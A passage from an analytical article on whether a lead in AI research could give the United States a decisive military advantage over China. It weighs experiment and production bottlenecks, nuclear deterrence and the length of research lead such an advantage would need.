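| 20% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 21 |

The tenfold speed-up in the submarine example therefore requires either a field where experiments take up less than a tenth of the time or a way to complete them much faster. Covid vaccines are an extreme case. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, then needed 11 months to make it, test it and get it authorized, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only about two days.

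AI can shorten the experimental stage by choosing better experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that it can compare all the earlier results with the competing hypotheses, at a scale no person could manage, and so design the next test better. If a laboratory would have tried 50 materials and AI picks the ten most promising, the work goes five times faster with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this choice as a separate problem, because an AI can produce far more candidates than any laboratory can handle. Having ten times as many ideas doesn't help a lab that can't tell which ones are good.

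Robots could also do more of the experiments. But James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be very expensive. Undersea sensors are even harder to test this way, because someone has to take a prototype to sea in different seasons and at different depths to find out how often it mistakes a wreck for a submarine.

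### Production, testing and training

The next step is to turn a working prototype into a weapon that troops can use in large numbers. The times in this table have different starting points, so they are only a rough guide.

| Weapon | Start | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | Development contract, October 2001 | First squadron ready for combat, July 2015 | Almost 14 years |
| LRASM anti-ship missile | Research program, 2009 | Ready for use on B-1 bombers, December 2018 | About 9 years |
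| B-21 bomber | Development contract, October 2015 | First flight, November 2023 | 8 years |
| Atomic bomb | Manhattan Project, August 1942 | First use, August 1945 | 3 years |
| LUCAS attack drone | Public unveiling, July 2025 | First squadron in the Middle East, December 2025 | 5 months |

The American LUCAS drone was developed quickly because it is a cheap copy of Iran's Shahed drone and required no new discoveries. The atomic bomb is a better precedent for a decisive new weapon. It took a huge wartime effort to develop, and even then the stockpile grew slowly. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to declassified government figures.

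Michael Horowitz dealt with these obstacles at the Pentagon. He told ChinaTalk that even with full funding, the factories that make the most advanced missiles can produce only a limited number and take a long time to expand. The Replicator program, which he helped run, was supposed to get thousands of cheap autonomous systems to the Pacific. Moving 0.05% of the defense budget to pay for its first part took more than 40 briefings to Congress.

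Shashank Joshi said in the same conversation that Britain's air force doesn't expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that militaries underestimate how soon AI will be good enough for such aircraft, but he thinks they may be right about how long it takes to design and build the aircraft.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes a related argument about organizations. Even if AI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people would still have to settle thousands of details about factories and suppliers, and thousands more about how units would use the drones. Many of these people would want different things, and a more intelligent machine couldn't resolve their disagreements by calculation alone. Fearon therefore thinks the greatest military benefit of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defense industry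 radically more efficient.

### AGI as a finish line

The idea of a decisive lead often depends on treating AGI as the end of a race. Horowitz criticized that view of AGI when ChinaTalk asked whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI. He doubts all three conditions needed for such an attack to make sense: that AGI would arrive in a single step, that coming second would be worthless, and that China could see exactly what to hit and when.

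He thinks AI may keep improving without any one moment at which it becomes AGI. People tend to stop calling something AI once computers can do it, so he thinks they could still be arguing in 15 years about whether AGI exists. Without such a moment, the leader would have somewhat better AI than the follower every month, but no sudden jump would make everything the follower owns obsolete.

This objection is weaker than it was when he made it in early 2025. Continuous progress can be very fast, and METR's estimate suggests it has accelerated. A decisive new weapon also doesn't require AGI. One good idea about magnetic sensors would be enough, and a model that was excellent at physics but poor at everything else might produce it.

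His doubts about second place are harder to answer, because the first country to test or use a new weapon shows everyone that it can work. The follower can then concentrate its research on the right idea and may not need to steal any secrets. Pruet and colleagues point out that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered a revolutionary kind of encryption and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers found it independently. A good enough AI might rediscover a secret weapon principle in the same way. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, they could be capable of it within the year.

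The follower can also counter a new weapon without copying it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that in Ukraine each advance in drones has led to new defenses, from targeted jamming to simple nets. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage also becomes the other side's most important target. The owner then has to keep replacing losses, so the rate of production limits how much the weapon can achieve.

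America's nuclear monopoly is a sobering precedent. It lasted four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The bomb was the most powerful weapon yet built and helped end the war with Japan, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

A government may not know at the time how much advantage a research lead gives it. In the RAND exercise by Predd and colleagues, participants learned that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. The participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give whoever had it a lasting advantage.

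### Why AGI might not disarm a nuclear power

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that AGI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed practically all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. He considers both very unlikely.

The first strike would be hard even if each attack were very likely to succeed. If the attacker has to destroy 100 launchers, and each attack has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to 90%, which still leaves the attacker with a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. The attacker would also have to know which of these figures was right without ever having rehearsed the operation.

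Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia depend on hidden submarines for their deterrent, so better undersea sensors would be a serious threat. But a defender could make its submarines harder to attack. Fearon cites a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies can't follow. A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons might disable them, but probably not for long.

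Missile defense has a similar weakness. Missiles that change course unpredictably, accompanied by cheap decoys, could overwhelm it. Even against a perfect missile defense, a country could still send a nuclear weapon by unmanned submarine or smuggle it in. Fearon observes that smugglers get large quantities of drugs into the United States despite great efforts to stop them. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but nuclear weapons might not be the main worry in that case.

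Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

Nuclear weapons don't rule out a limited war, for example over Taiwan. Fearon accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. The effect would depend on whether the defender had time to adapt, for instance by moving missiles onto submarines and mobile launchers. If both sides had such AI, he expects it to favor defense, because attackers have to come into the open, which better sensors make deadlier. Weisiger agrees that well-supplied defenders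 would become harder to dislodge. So a new weapon could decide whether an invasion of Taiwan succeeds, but probably not whether China or the United States survives as a great power.

### How long a lead would have to be

For a limited war, six months alone with a new weapon might be decisive, if the weapon existed in large numbers and the war took place in that period. The time that the leading country has the weapon to itself is:

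time alone = research lead + rival's time to develop and build the weapon − leader's time to do so

If both countries take equally long to turn research into a usable weapon, a six-month research lead gives the United States six months as the only country with that weapon, however long it takes to build. But any difference in speed matters more on a longer project. China might be faster because it has more factories, or because it knows from the American program which idea works. The table shows the research lead the United States would need to keep those six months if China took 20% less time. It is based on one month for discovery, two years for experiments, and either five or 12 years for production, testing and training. Five years is roughly the Pentagon's target for its faster acquisition route, and 12 years is roughly its average for major programs.

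| What the weapon requires | Lead required at today's pace | Lead required if AI makes experiments and production ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery only, such as a way to break encryption | 6 months | 6 months |
| Discovery and experiments | 11 months | 7 months |
| The same, plus 5 years of production, testing and training | 23 months | 8 months |
| The same, but with 12 years of production, testing and training | 40 months | 10 months |

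The current American lead of six to nine months is therefore enough for the first kind of weapon but, at today's pace, not for the others. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be enough for the second kind and perhaps the third. If China were instead 20% slower, the United States would need a lead of only one month for a weapon that required discovery and experiments, and no lead for one that also required years of production.

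The last column contains the best reply to doubts that wonder weapons are possible. AI that can design a weapon may also be able to design the factory, program its robots, simulate many of the tests and train the troops. If AI made all this ten times faster in both countries, China's 20% advantage would be about two months instead of years, and a nine-month lead could be enough for all but the slowest projects. Horowitz accepts that AI might help the United States change both what it manufactures and how.

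So far there is much more evidence that AI speeds up discovery than that it speeds up production. A new missile plant still needs concrete, machine tools, explosives, permits and money from Congress. If AI did speed up production, it would also help China, which has many more shipyards and factories to use it in. China could start using a slightly older model in all of them while the United States was still building its new plants.
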